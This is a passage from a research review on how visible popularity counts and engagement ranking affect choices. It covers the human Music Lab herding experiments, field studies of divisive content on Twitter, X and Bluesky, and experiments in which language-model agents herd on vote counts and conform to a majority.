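The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 influence worlds. The exception was a world in experiment 2 where people chose a song that was not especially popular in other worlds more often than the usual favourite in both halves. In experiment 1, later choices matched independent appeal almost as closely as they would have without any counts. In experiment 2, where popular songs were also at the top of the list, later choices still matched appeal less closely than they would have without counts.

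This does not contradict the finding that success was unpredictable. Salganik and colleagues measured differences in share, whereas van de Rijt looked at rank. Visible counts can greatly increase a better song's lead without putting a worse song ahead for long.

Because none of the earlier experiments had run long enough to settle, van de Rijt ran a new one with 5,068 people. They made seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers, two pieces of music or two film stars running for president. When counts were hidden, the weaker option in each pair received 31% to 41% of choices. Most participants saw counts that began with about 93% in favour of the weaker option. The first 100 of these participants chose the weaker option about half the time, and the next 100 chose it somewhat less. The better option eventually took the lead in all seven pairs.

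The correction was reliable but slow. Suppose the weaker option starts with a false lead of 119 votes to 8, then wins 50% of the first 100 choices, 45% of the next 100 and 40% after that. It would stay ahead in the displayed count until about 700 people had chosen. Most posts leave a feed sooner than that, which may be why the false upvote in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues still affected the final scores.

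Correction also depends on people being able to see the less popular option. In another version of the experiment, each person saw only what two randomly selected earlier participants had chosen, along with the counts. If both had chosen the same option, the program recorded that option automatically. Let *s* be the weaker option's current share and *q* the chance that someone who sees both options picks it. Its chance of winning the next choice is

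*s*² + 2*s*(1 − *s*)*q*

This is at least *s* whenever *q* is at least one half. When everyone sees both options, an option with 93% of the votes must win 93% of the next choices to keep its share. Here it needs to win only half of the choices made by participants who see both options, and at the start only 13% of participants saw both. The weaker option passed that threshold in two of the seven pairs, the film-star election and a choice between environmental proposals, and kept its lead in both.

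A feed that shows only its top posts is more like this kind of limited exposure than like the Music Lab list, where participants could always scroll down to an unpopular song. Van de Rijt concludes that bad options stay popular more often because people never encounter the alternatives than because they want to follow the crowd.

### Extremity went unmeasured

This research concerns taste and approval, and none of it measured whether popularity favours extreme items. The closest evidence is the herding that Muchnik and colleagues found on political stories. But they sorted comments by the topic of the story and did not grade how partisan or hostile each comment was, so a false upvote may have helped mild political comments as much as furious ones.

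Self-correction returns popularity to what people choose on their own, which is not necessarily moderate. If people already prefer outrage when no counts are visible, self-correction would restore outrage to the top. Music Lab also used a fixed set of songs. No band wrote new ones in imitation of the winners, so the experiments could not show whether success changes what people produce. To test for a bias towards extremes, researchers would have to grade the items for extremity beforehand, then check whether visible counts help extreme items more than mild ones that are equally popular when people choose without seeing counts.

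## Field experiments on engagement ranking and divisive posts

The suspicion that approval favours extreme posts comes largely from research on human social media. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and politicians. People shared posts about the opposing political side more often than posts about the author's own side. The percentage increase in shares associated with words about opponents was 4.8 times the increase associated with negative words. But people who follow a combative politician may already want combative posts, so this correlation can't isolate the effect of a platform's ranking.

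### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared two feeds for each participant. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while an overlay hid the page. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. At about that time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, using ten kinds of reaction that included retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

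Participants then rated all these tweets in random order. For each one, they judged which emotions the author expressed, reported their own emotions, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also placed it on a scale from far left to far right and judged whether the author was hostile to the opposing side.

The table gives the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological feed, in standard deviations (SD) of ratings within the chronological feed.

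| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would make the average tweet in the engagement feed angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one. The engagement feed was also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, both by 0.24 SD. Its tweets made readers feel worse about the opposing side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD). The pattern was similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets.

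The last row of the table is the most relevant to what a vote means. Participants liked the political tweets in the engagement feed less than those in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a related mismatch on X, formerly Twitter, between people's feeds and the values they profess. They recruited 715 Americans, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. Replies made up only 6.8% of these users' interactions but seemed to have a disproportionate effect on the ranking, according to Slashdot's summary of that article. Someone who replies to an infuriating post to object to it may therefore see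 more posts like it.

The audit does not completely isolate the effect of ranking. In 2023 the platform's algorithmic feed also included posts from accounts the user did not follow, so some of the extra anger may have come from the wider choice of posts rather than their order. The audit could also understate the effect of ranking, because past rankings influenced whom people followed and perhaps what authors wrote. The chronological feed may therefore already have contained some of the anger that engagement ranking encourages.

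### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to build a third feed for each person. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted tweets like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want them. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new feed, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and was less partisan and hostile.

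Almost all of the drop in hostility, however, came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Suppose a Democrat's engagement feed has two tweets that attack Democrats and three that attack Republicans. Reranking by stated preference might remove the first two and keep the other three. The number of hostile tweets falls from five to three, but the reader sees as many attacks on Republicans as before and fewer tweets from Republicans. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the stated-preference feed and the engagement feed.

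When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents, hostile content fell sharply without the side effect of raising the share of tweets from the reader's own side. Both versions of the ranking had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had picked half of them. A platform could draw on a much larger pool, which might contain more civil tweets from the other side.

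### Whether authors learn to write what earns approval

A ranking that promotes angry posts changes what people read, but it creates a feedback loop only if people also write more of what succeeds. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks*, tested this on 7,331 Twitter users who had written 12.7 million tweets. Users whose outrage earned likes and shares became more likely to express outrage again. Two experiments with 240 people in total, in which the researchers controlled the feedback, supported this finding. Feedback had less effect in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common and users could see that it was the norm.

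People can also pick up a norm without being rewarded for following it. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four experiments on a simulated platform with 7,295 participants. Engagement ranking filled the feed with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's own side. Participants overestimated how normal it was to post such content, and this misperception helped explain why they intended to post more of it, although intentions are weaker evidence than actual posts.

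In a later field experiment, William Brady and colleagues randomly gave 2,000 Democrats and Republicans on Bluesky one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement-based feed carried about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Participants came to see more hostility between the parties in their network, but their actual posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

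This is consistent with the 2021 results. The Bluesky experiment changed what participants read but mostly did not change the audience that rewarded or ignored their posts. It also lasted only two months. Still, it found a large rise in exposure without a detectable change in what people wrote, so one cannot infer a change in what people write from a rise in exposure.

The third feed in the experiment reduced the influence of frequent posters that engagement ranking tends to amplify. People saw less toxicity and outrage than with the engagement feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. The researchers attribute much of the toxicity to a small number of extreme users. A few prolific users may therefore account for part of what looks like a population's taste for outrage.

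### Moving hostile posts up or down

Comparisons between whole feeds do not show which posts affect readers. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved only hostile political posts in the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign. They measured affective polarisation, which is dislike of people who support the opposing party, by asking participants how warmly they felt towards those people on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

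A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. These made up 10.6% of what participants saw in the first three days, before the researchers changed anything. For the next seven days, the extension pushed hostile posts far down one group's feeds and added an average of about 11 a day to another group's. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order.

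People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their controls (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. In surveys inside the feed, the first group also reported about 5 points less anger on a scale of 0 to 100, and the second group about 5 points more. These emotional effects had faded by the post-experiment survey.

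Reports of the effect on engagement differ. The 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they reacted at a slightly higher rate to the posts they saw.

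The preprint also reports that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If this held generally, engagement ranking would promote hostility mainly by promoting politics. But Milli and colleagues found that political tweets in the engagement feed were much angrier than those in the chronological feed. The results may differ because X had already chosen the posts in Piccardi's experiment for their expected engagement, so a moderate post had to be unusually engaging to appear at all.

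### Longer experiments and null results

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test and found smaller effects. For up to six months around the 2024 election, they altered the feeds of people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a desktop computer. The 9,386 participants were split into a control group and five groups with different ranking rules. Two rules reordered posts to favour constructive ones, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that defied party stereotypes and the other with posts that a language model predicted would interest both parties. The fifth added news from credible sources.

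Across all five rules, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. The main index of polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, which on a bell curve would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Only two rules had a significant effect on their own, the one that added news (0.044 SD) and the one that both raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones (0.042 SD). Only raising constructive posts had no significant effect, but the experiment could not establish that this rule differed from the one that also lowered toxic posts.

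Seven of the ten main outcomes, including support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news, did not change significantly. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so a less divisive feed did not always reduce use. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people would then have a reason to write their posts differently, but their experiment could not test this.

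In earlier experiments during the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some users, removed reshared posts for others, and showed a third group less content from like-minded sources. None of these changes detectably affected polarisation or other political attitudes, although the chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw.

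Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching off a ranking algorithm might not undo its effects. In 2023 they paid X users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and 4,965 people finished. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because users kept following the conservative activists they had followed when the algorithm promoted them.

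This lasting effect is a reason to be cautious about the Meta results. But it does not show that ranking polarises people, because even those who had just switched to X's algorithm did not come to dislike the other party more. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a large effect. The human evidence is therefore much stronger on what engagement ranking shows people than on how it changes their attitudes.

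### What carries over to agents

Several causes of the human pattern may be missing in agents. People report 0.19 SD more outrage when they are on Twitter than at other times, according to *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht, 2024). *Morality in the anthropocene*, a review of moral psychology online, traces such reactions to instincts that helped people live in small groups, such as the urge to punish wrongdoers. Language models did not evolve in such groups. An agent also has no party to defend unless its persona or owner gives it one.

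The usual measures of engagement also mean something different for agents. People stay on a feed while it holds their attention, but agents visit on a timer. A person's reply can be a sign that a post provoked them, but the OpenClaw agents that Wilson and colleagues ran had instructions to comment on three posts at every visit, so they would have left about as many comments on a calm feed as on an angry one.

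Agents can still pick up human habits through training. Language models learn from large amounts of online text, some of it written by people competing for likes and shares, so they may both imitate the style of successful posts and favor posts written that way. Developers then train the models further to be polite and helpful, which may counteract this. Only testing which posts agents prefer can show which influence is stronger.

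The mistake about norms seems more likely to carry over to agents, because it requires no anger. People can compare a feed full of outrage with conversations elsewhere, but an agent may have little besides the feed to indicate what others on the platform usually write. Agents could also keep following the same accounts after the ranking changes, as users did on X. Wilson and colleagues told their agents to follow authors they had upvoted several times, so a few weeks of a skewed feed could leave an agent following a skewed set of accounts.

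The comparison is also limited because Twitter's ranking counted replies and time spent, which can reward posts that readers dislike. A feed ordered only by upvotes doesn't use those signals, so the audit may overstate how much such a feed would favour anger, even among people. But agents instructed to upvote whatever is interesting could still upvote posts they would not choose for their feed. Researchers could measure this gap by asking agents which posts they would choose and comparing the answers with their upvotes.

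## The Music Lab experiment repeated with language models

In the Music Lab experiment, Salganik and colleagues ran parallel markets that started out alike and showed that people herd. Hashemi and colleagues applied the same method to 168,480 agents running on 13 language models. Visible popularity counts changed what the agents recommended in all 13 models, and in most models the effect was larger than the effect on people's downloads in Music Lab. Unlike people, the agents did not reliably drift back towards the songs they would have chosen on their own.

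### Seventeen worlds for each model

A language model might have read about the original Music Lab songs during training, so the researchers made 48 new songs with Suno, a music generator. They gave the agents only the titles and lyrics, which average about 150 words per song.

Each agent acted once. Its prompt gave it two favourite music genres and an age, gender and country that roughly matched the original participants. It chose four titles, read their lyrics, and could then recommend any number of the four. Each recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent acted.

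For each model, 1,440 agents made up an independent world without counts. Another 16 worlds of 720 agents each showed the counts. Eight of these shuffled the lists (weak influence), and eight sorted them by popularity (strong influence). The counts appeared at both steps, so they could affect both which lyrics an agent read and how it judged them.

Five of the models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano. The other eight, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, answered directly. All agents in a given world used the same model.

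### Two ways to measure the effect

Herding can pull a population away from its own taste, and it can pull parallel populations in different directions. The researchers measured the first effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all songs of [share with counts visible × ln(share with counts visible ÷ independent appeal)]

It is zero when the counts change nothing. A song that nobody recommended in the independent world would make the ratio infinite, so the researchers first added half a recommendation to every song's count. They measured the second effect with unpredictability, as in the human experiment.

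Suppose there are only three songs and two influence worlds:

| Song | Independent appeal | Share in world 1 | Share in world 2 | Gap between worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| B | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| C | 20% | 10% | 70% | 60 points |

In world 1 the favourite has pulled further ahead, and the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.09. In world 2 the least appealing song has won, and the divergence is 0.63. The Gini coefficient is the same in both worlds because it doesn't depend on which song is ahead. Unpredictability is the average gap between a song's shares in the two worlds, which is 40 percentage points. If world 2 had matched world 1, unpredictability would be zero, but the divergence would still be 0.09 because the counts would have exaggerated the same taste in both worlds.

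### How far the counts moved choices

The models' mean divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence, where it was 1.19. With natural logarithms, that means a typical recommendation under strong influence went to a song with 3.3 times the share it had when counts were hidden. For people, the multiple was about 1.35.

The average unpredictability scores can be converted into the share of recommendations that would have to move to other songs for two sets to match. That share was about 7% for two random halves of an independent world, which were nearly identical. For two parallel worlds under strong influence, it was about 57% on average, with 37% for reasoning models and 70% for the others.

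Agents herded more when the list was in order of popularity. Their mean divergence was 65% higher than with counts alone, and it rose in 12 of the 13 models. The ratio of their divergence to people's still fell from nine to four, because people's divergence rose nearly fourfold between the two Music Lab experiments.

These ratios may also exaggerate the difference between models and people. Although the personas had different favourite genres, the agents' independent choices were more concentrated than people's, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.45 compared with 0.19. Agents choosing independently therefore rarely picked some songs, and the divergence increases more when a song rises from a very small share. A rise from 0.2% to 20% adds 0.92 to the total, while a rise from 1% to 20% adds 0.60.

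Other measures give a more mixed picture:

| | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in Gini coefficient, weak influence | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Rise in Gini coefficient, strong influence | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Correlation of shares with independent appeal, weak | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Correlation of shares with independent appeal, strong | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of first 30 choosers with later ones, weak | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
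| Correlation of first 30 choosers with later ones, strong | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Visible counts increased the inequality of success more among people than among reasoning models, although the models started from a Gini coefficient of 0.53, which left less room for an increase. Under strong influence, reasoning models also stayed closer to their independent taste than people did. Models that answer directly were more susceptible than people on every measure in the table.

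### Early choices and the missing correction

The first 30 agents made up about 4% of an influence world, but their choices predicted those of the remaining 690 very well. In Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the Gemma models, the correlation between early and later choices was 0.998 under strong influence. The correlation between final shares and independent appeal was only 0.12, so the later agents almost exactly reproduced a ranking that had little to do with what the model chose on its own.

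If all agents share a taste, the first 30 will predict the rest even when nobody sees any counts, so a high correlation with the first 30 does not prove herding by itself. Better evidence is how much better early choices predicted later ones than independent appeal did. Under strong influence, the difference between the two correlations averaged 0.19 for reasoning models and 0.60 for the others. Independent appeal was the better predictor only for GPT-5 under weak influence.

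Hashemi and colleagues tested for self-correction by repeating van de Rijt's comparison of earlier and later choices, which had found self-correction in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Among the models, some worlds moved towards independent appeal and others moved away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero.

A change near zero can have two causes. GPT-5's shares stayed close to independent appeal throughout (correlations of 0.89 and 0.82 under weak and strong influence), so there was little to correct. Gemma 3 4B had a lot to correct, but its rankings were mostly fixed before the first 30 agents had finished.

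The worlds may also have been too small to show a slow recovery. Each had 720 agents, and people in van de Rijt's experiment could take hundreds of choices to overturn a false lead. As in the urn models, whether a longer run would allow a recovery depends on how steeply the agents respond to counts.

### Numbers and list position

Agents that fetch the newest posts with their vote counts, as Wilson and colleagues' agents did on Moltbook, face conditions similar to those in the weak-influence worlds. A vote-ranked feed that displays its counts is closer to strong influence. Comparing weak and strong influence can therefore help show how much harm ranking adds beyond that of displaying vote counts.

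When models saw popularity counts alone, in a shuffled list, every model's choices still differed significantly from its independent ones, so a preference for the top of the list can't explain the difference. Sorting the list by popularity weakened the link between success and independent appeal in 11 of 13 models and raised unpredictability in 12. It did not reliably make success more unequal, since the Gini coefficient rose in only nine.

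Sorting could add to the effect through position or by drawing attention to popularity. The researchers checked which positions the agents chose from when the list was in random order and showed no counts. Most models chose about equally from all 48 positions. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured the top, whereas people favoured it strongly. If the agents were still indifferent to position when counts were visible, most of the extra effect came from popularity. For people, more of it would have come from position, so the comparison under strong influence would understate how much more the models herd than people do.

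But sorting the list could have changed how agents read it, particularly as the prompt told them the titles were in order of recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues suggest testing this directly by sorting the list from least to most popular. Agents that follow popularity would then choose from the bottom, and agents that favour early positions would choose from the top. The experiment also had no world that sorted songs by popularity but hid the numbers, so it can't show the effect of position alone.

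Position mattered much more in a shopping experiment. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) asked three models to choose one of eight products on a mock shopping page and randomised the products' positions. All three models favoured the top row but preferred different columns. For Claude Sonnet 4, a product chosen 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Position effects remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, and telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce them. Agents that are indifferent to position among song titles may therefore still be influenced by it in a feed.

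### Reasoning, capability and two further checks

Models that scored higher on general tests herded less. Hashemi and colleagues compared their results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, scientific reasoning and other skills. Scores ranged from 1 for Gemma 3 4B to 48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. A correlation of −1 would mean that every higher-scoring model diverged less. For unpredictability relative to each model's independent baseline, the correlations were −0.73 under strong influence and −0.72 under weak influence.

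The reasoning models were also more capable, averaging 32 on the index compared with 11 for the others, so 13 models are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from that of general capability. Two exceptions suggest that capability matters apart from reasoning. Under strong influence, all the reasoning models except GPT-5 nano, which scores only 19, diverged less than every non-reasoning model. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered without reasoning but scores 24, and under weak influence its shares stayed closer to independent appeal than those of three reasoning models. The models also differ in size and training, either of which could explain the pattern.

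Agents still paid attention to popularity when they reasoned. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned it in every log. The researchers expect newer models to herd less on tasks this simple, but they warn that harder tasks, conversation between agents and rewards for agreement could increase herding.

They also checked two settings that might have produced the herding. One was temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.7 in the eight non-reasoning models raised their mean divergence slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75, so the cascades did not depend on especially random answers. Less randomness can help a leader because fewer agents choose something else.

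Agents herded somewhat less when they read 12 lyrics instead of four. Under strong influence, mean divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell in every model. Unpredictability fell by only about a sixth, so parallel worlds still ended up with very different winners. An agent that reads further down a feed would probably depend less on the counts, but agents here still herded after reading a quarter of the catalogue.

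### A simulated Weibo

Choosing songs from a fixed list is very different from reacting to posts in a feed. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated a platform like Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, with 558 agents running on Qwen-8B, a small open model. The agents' profiles and many of their follower links came from real Weibo users, and the simulation started with 50 real posts about the AI company DeepSeek.

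The simulation covered one day in three-minute steps, and at each step every agent had a 1% chance of waking. An agent that woke saw between 7 and 33 posts, each with the likes and reshares it had received so far. The agent could read a post without reacting, like it, repost it, or quote it with a comment. The researchers varied the number of posts and what the prompt said about typical behaviour. They let the like and reshare counts build up as the agents reacted.

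Agents reacted far more often to posts that already had more reactions. The researchers report an odds ratio of 102, which means that the odds of an agent reacting to a post multiplied by 102 for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the post's earlier reactions. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25.

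In the condition with the shortest feed and no statement about typical behaviour, the fitted odds of reacting to a post with a popularity score of zero are 0.062, a probability of 5.8%. At a score of one, the odds are 0.062 × 102 ≈ 6.3, a probability of 86%. The 102-fold increase in odds therefore makes the agent about 15 times as likely to react. Peng and colleagues do not give the base of the logarithm used in the score. One unit is a tenfold increase in earlier reactions if the base is 10, but a 2.7-fold increase if the logarithm is natural.

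The figure of 102 also applies only to that condition. For the longest feed, combining the published coefficients gives an odds ratio of about 45 when the prompt has no statement about typical behaviour, 19 when it describes liking as typical, and nearly 3,000 when it describes reposting as typical. Agents in the reposting condition reacted to only about 2% of posts, so a few popular posts may be responsible for the very high estimate. Still, a sentence about what others usually do seems to have changed how closely reactions followed the counts, even though it didn't mention the counts.

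### Why a popular post may simply be a good one

The strong association between earlier and later reactions does not show how much herding contributed to it, because a post that appeals to agents would attract more reactions both earlier and later even if no agent looked at the count.

Suppose each agent likes post A with probability 20% and post B with probability 2%, regardless of how many likes the posts already have. After 100 agents have seen each post, A has about 20 likes and B has about 2. The odds that the next agent likes each post are 0.25 for A and 0.0204 for B. An analyst who knew only the counts would find that the post with ten times as many likes has about 12 times the odds of being liked again, even though no agent is herding.

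The regression by Peng and colleagues adjusts for the length of the feed and the wording of the prompt but not for the appeal of individual posts. They deliberately kept the feedback loop intact, but as a result they could not isolate the effect of the counts. An independent world, like the one in Music Lab, would have measured each post's appeal. Assigning the counts at random would also have isolated their effect, because random counts don't depend on a post's appeal.

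Allouah and colleagues did randomise the number of reviews shown for each product, along with its price and rating. Doubling the number of reviews raised the odds of choosing a product by 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, 42% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67% for GPT-4.1. The odds ratios per unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of reviews were between 1.5 and 2.1, far below 102.

The difference affects whether a lead would last. In the shopping experiment, the odds of choosing a product grew roughly as its review count raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.7. If two products were otherwise identical and one had 80% of the reviews, it would win only about 64% to 74% of the next choices, so its lead would shrink. If Peng's odds ratio of 102 were entirely due to herding, the odds of a reaction would grow at least as fast as the square of the earlier reactions, which could easily produce runaway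 winners. The tasks are too different to attribute the whole gap to the posts' own appeal. For example, shoppers also saw prices and ratings, so the number of reviews had less influence on their choices.

An earlier study seeded false counts and let agents add to them. In *Exploring the Choice Behavior of Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a question-and-answer site modelled on Quora and let four GPT and Llama models browse it. When all counts started at zero, showing them led every model to concentrate its views on fewer questions. The ranking of questions was still similar to the one without counts, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.84.

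The researchers then gave the nine least popular questions 50 false views each. Those questions drew many more new views, and some became very popular. Because the nine had scored lowest, a few would have recovered by chance, but chance probably would not have made them favourites. Most of the questions that had been popular without view counts stayed popular. Like the inverted charts in Music Lab, the false views made weak items more popular without erasing the agents' own preferences.

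### From songs to posts

The comparison with humans is rough because nobody has run people and models through the same task. Music Lab participants listened to as many songs as they liked and decided whether to download them, whereas the agents had to pick four songs, read the lyrics and judge whether to recommend them. An agent may also learn less about lyrics from a title than a teenager learned about a song from its title and the band's name, and choosers rely more on counts when they have little other information. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark. Comparisons between the 13 models do not have this problem. Having people read the same lyrics and follow the same steps would show how much of the gap between people and models is due to the models.

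Each population ran on a single model, while a public platform may host many. Agents on different models might start competing cascades. The more capable agents might vote independently and slow the herding, or they might follow a lead that weaker models had created. No agent returned to the list, remembered an earlier visit or read another agent's reasons, though agents in deployed networks do all three.

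The wording of the prompt may matter too. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 classic social experiments with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Luna. The best model reproduced the direction of the human effect in 66% of runs and reversed it in 21%, a net score of 0.45. In experiments on networks and communication, the eight models reversed the human result almost as often as they reproduced it. Paraphrasing only the instruction that set up the agents' role moved the best model's net score between 0.22 and 0.59. Hashemi and colleagues used one wording for each condition, so other wordings could produce stronger or weaker herding.

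The song experiment tests whether counts change votes. It cannot show whether extreme items gain from them, because the researchers did not grade the lyrics for sensational, political, toxic or misaligned content. The question-and-answer site gives a better idea of what agents prefer before they see any counts. With counts hidden, all four models favoured questions about technology and science, and most neglected history and the arts. Visible counts then concentrated views further, largely on questions the models already preferred.

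## Experiments on conformity and populations that settle against their own leaning

The agents in the song experiment each acted once and could not take a recommendation back, whereas an agent that takes a side on a political question can change it later. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied populations of agents that keep revising their positions. They found that a population can stay on the side its own model tends to reject if enough agents start there.

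### Fifty agents and a two-sided question

The main experiments used 50 agents running on the same model. Each agent started with one of two positions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At every step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it the positions of the other 49 and prompted it to choose which opinion to support. The prompt contained no instruction to agree and no reward for agreeing. The agent had no memory and did not see its own earlier position. The program shuffled the list and gave the agents new random names each time.

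The balance of opinion is

*m* = (agents for A − agents for B) ÷ all agents

It runs from −1 (all for B) to 1 (all for A). A split of 40 to 10 gives 0.6.

One question contrasted "gender self-identification" with "biological sex classification". With Gemma 3 27B, populations that started evenly split consistently settled on gender self-identification. When only 15 of the 50 agents started on that side, some runs ended near unanimity for it and others near unanimity against it. When only five started there, almost all runs ended with biological sex classification. On the energy question, the same model settled on renewable energy from every starting point. Llama 3.1 8B moved towards gender self-identification from every starting point, so the result depends on both the question and the model.

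### The pull of the majority and the model's own leaning

De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose A at different balances, for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. One formula fitted nearly all of them:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

*P* is the probability of choosing A. Tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape, so *P* rises from 0 to 1. β is how strongly the majority influences the agent. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high values it nearly always chooses the majority option. *h* is the model's own leaning, positive if it favours A. Since *h* is added to *m*, a leaning of 0.2 has the same effect as a 60–40 majority for A.

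With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent chooses A 69% of the time when the others are evenly split. When 90% of them support B, it chooses A 8% of the time.

### Deriving the boundary

If every agent chooses A with probability *P*, the average balance is *P* − (1 − *P*), or 2*P* − 1, which equals tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. The population is at rest when this matches the balance the agents already see:

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]

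The number of solutions determines whether a population can get stuck.

1. Where the right-hand side is larger than *m*, new choices push the balance towards A. Where it is smaller, they push it towards B.
2. The right-hand side never rises more steeply than β. If β is 1 or less, there is only one solution, so the population always returns to the same place.
3. If β is above 1 and the leaning is weak, there are three solutions. The outer two are stable, one on each side. The middle one is a tipping point between them.
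4. A stronger leaning towards A brings the tipping point closer to the stable point on B's side, until the two merge and vanish. At that moment both sides of the equation have the same slope, so β(1 − *m*²) = 1 and *m* = −√(1 − 1/β).
5. Putting this value back into the equation gives the largest leaning at which a population can still stay stuck on B's side:

*h*꜀ = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β)) ÷ β

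For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its inverse tanh is 0.881, so the boundary is 0.707 − 0.881/2 ≈ 0.27. The last column below shows what the boundary means for behaviour.

| β | Boundary *h*꜀ | How often an agent at the boundary picks its preferred side when the others are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

A clear preference therefore does little to stop a population from settling against it if the majority's pull is strong. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, well inside the boundary, a population that starts with less than about 40% for A tends to fall until only 3% or 4% support it, even though each agent would choose A 60% of the time if the others were evenly split. In a finite population, a long enough run of chance choices could still move it out of this state, so such states are long-lived but not permanent.

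### How many questions can trap a population

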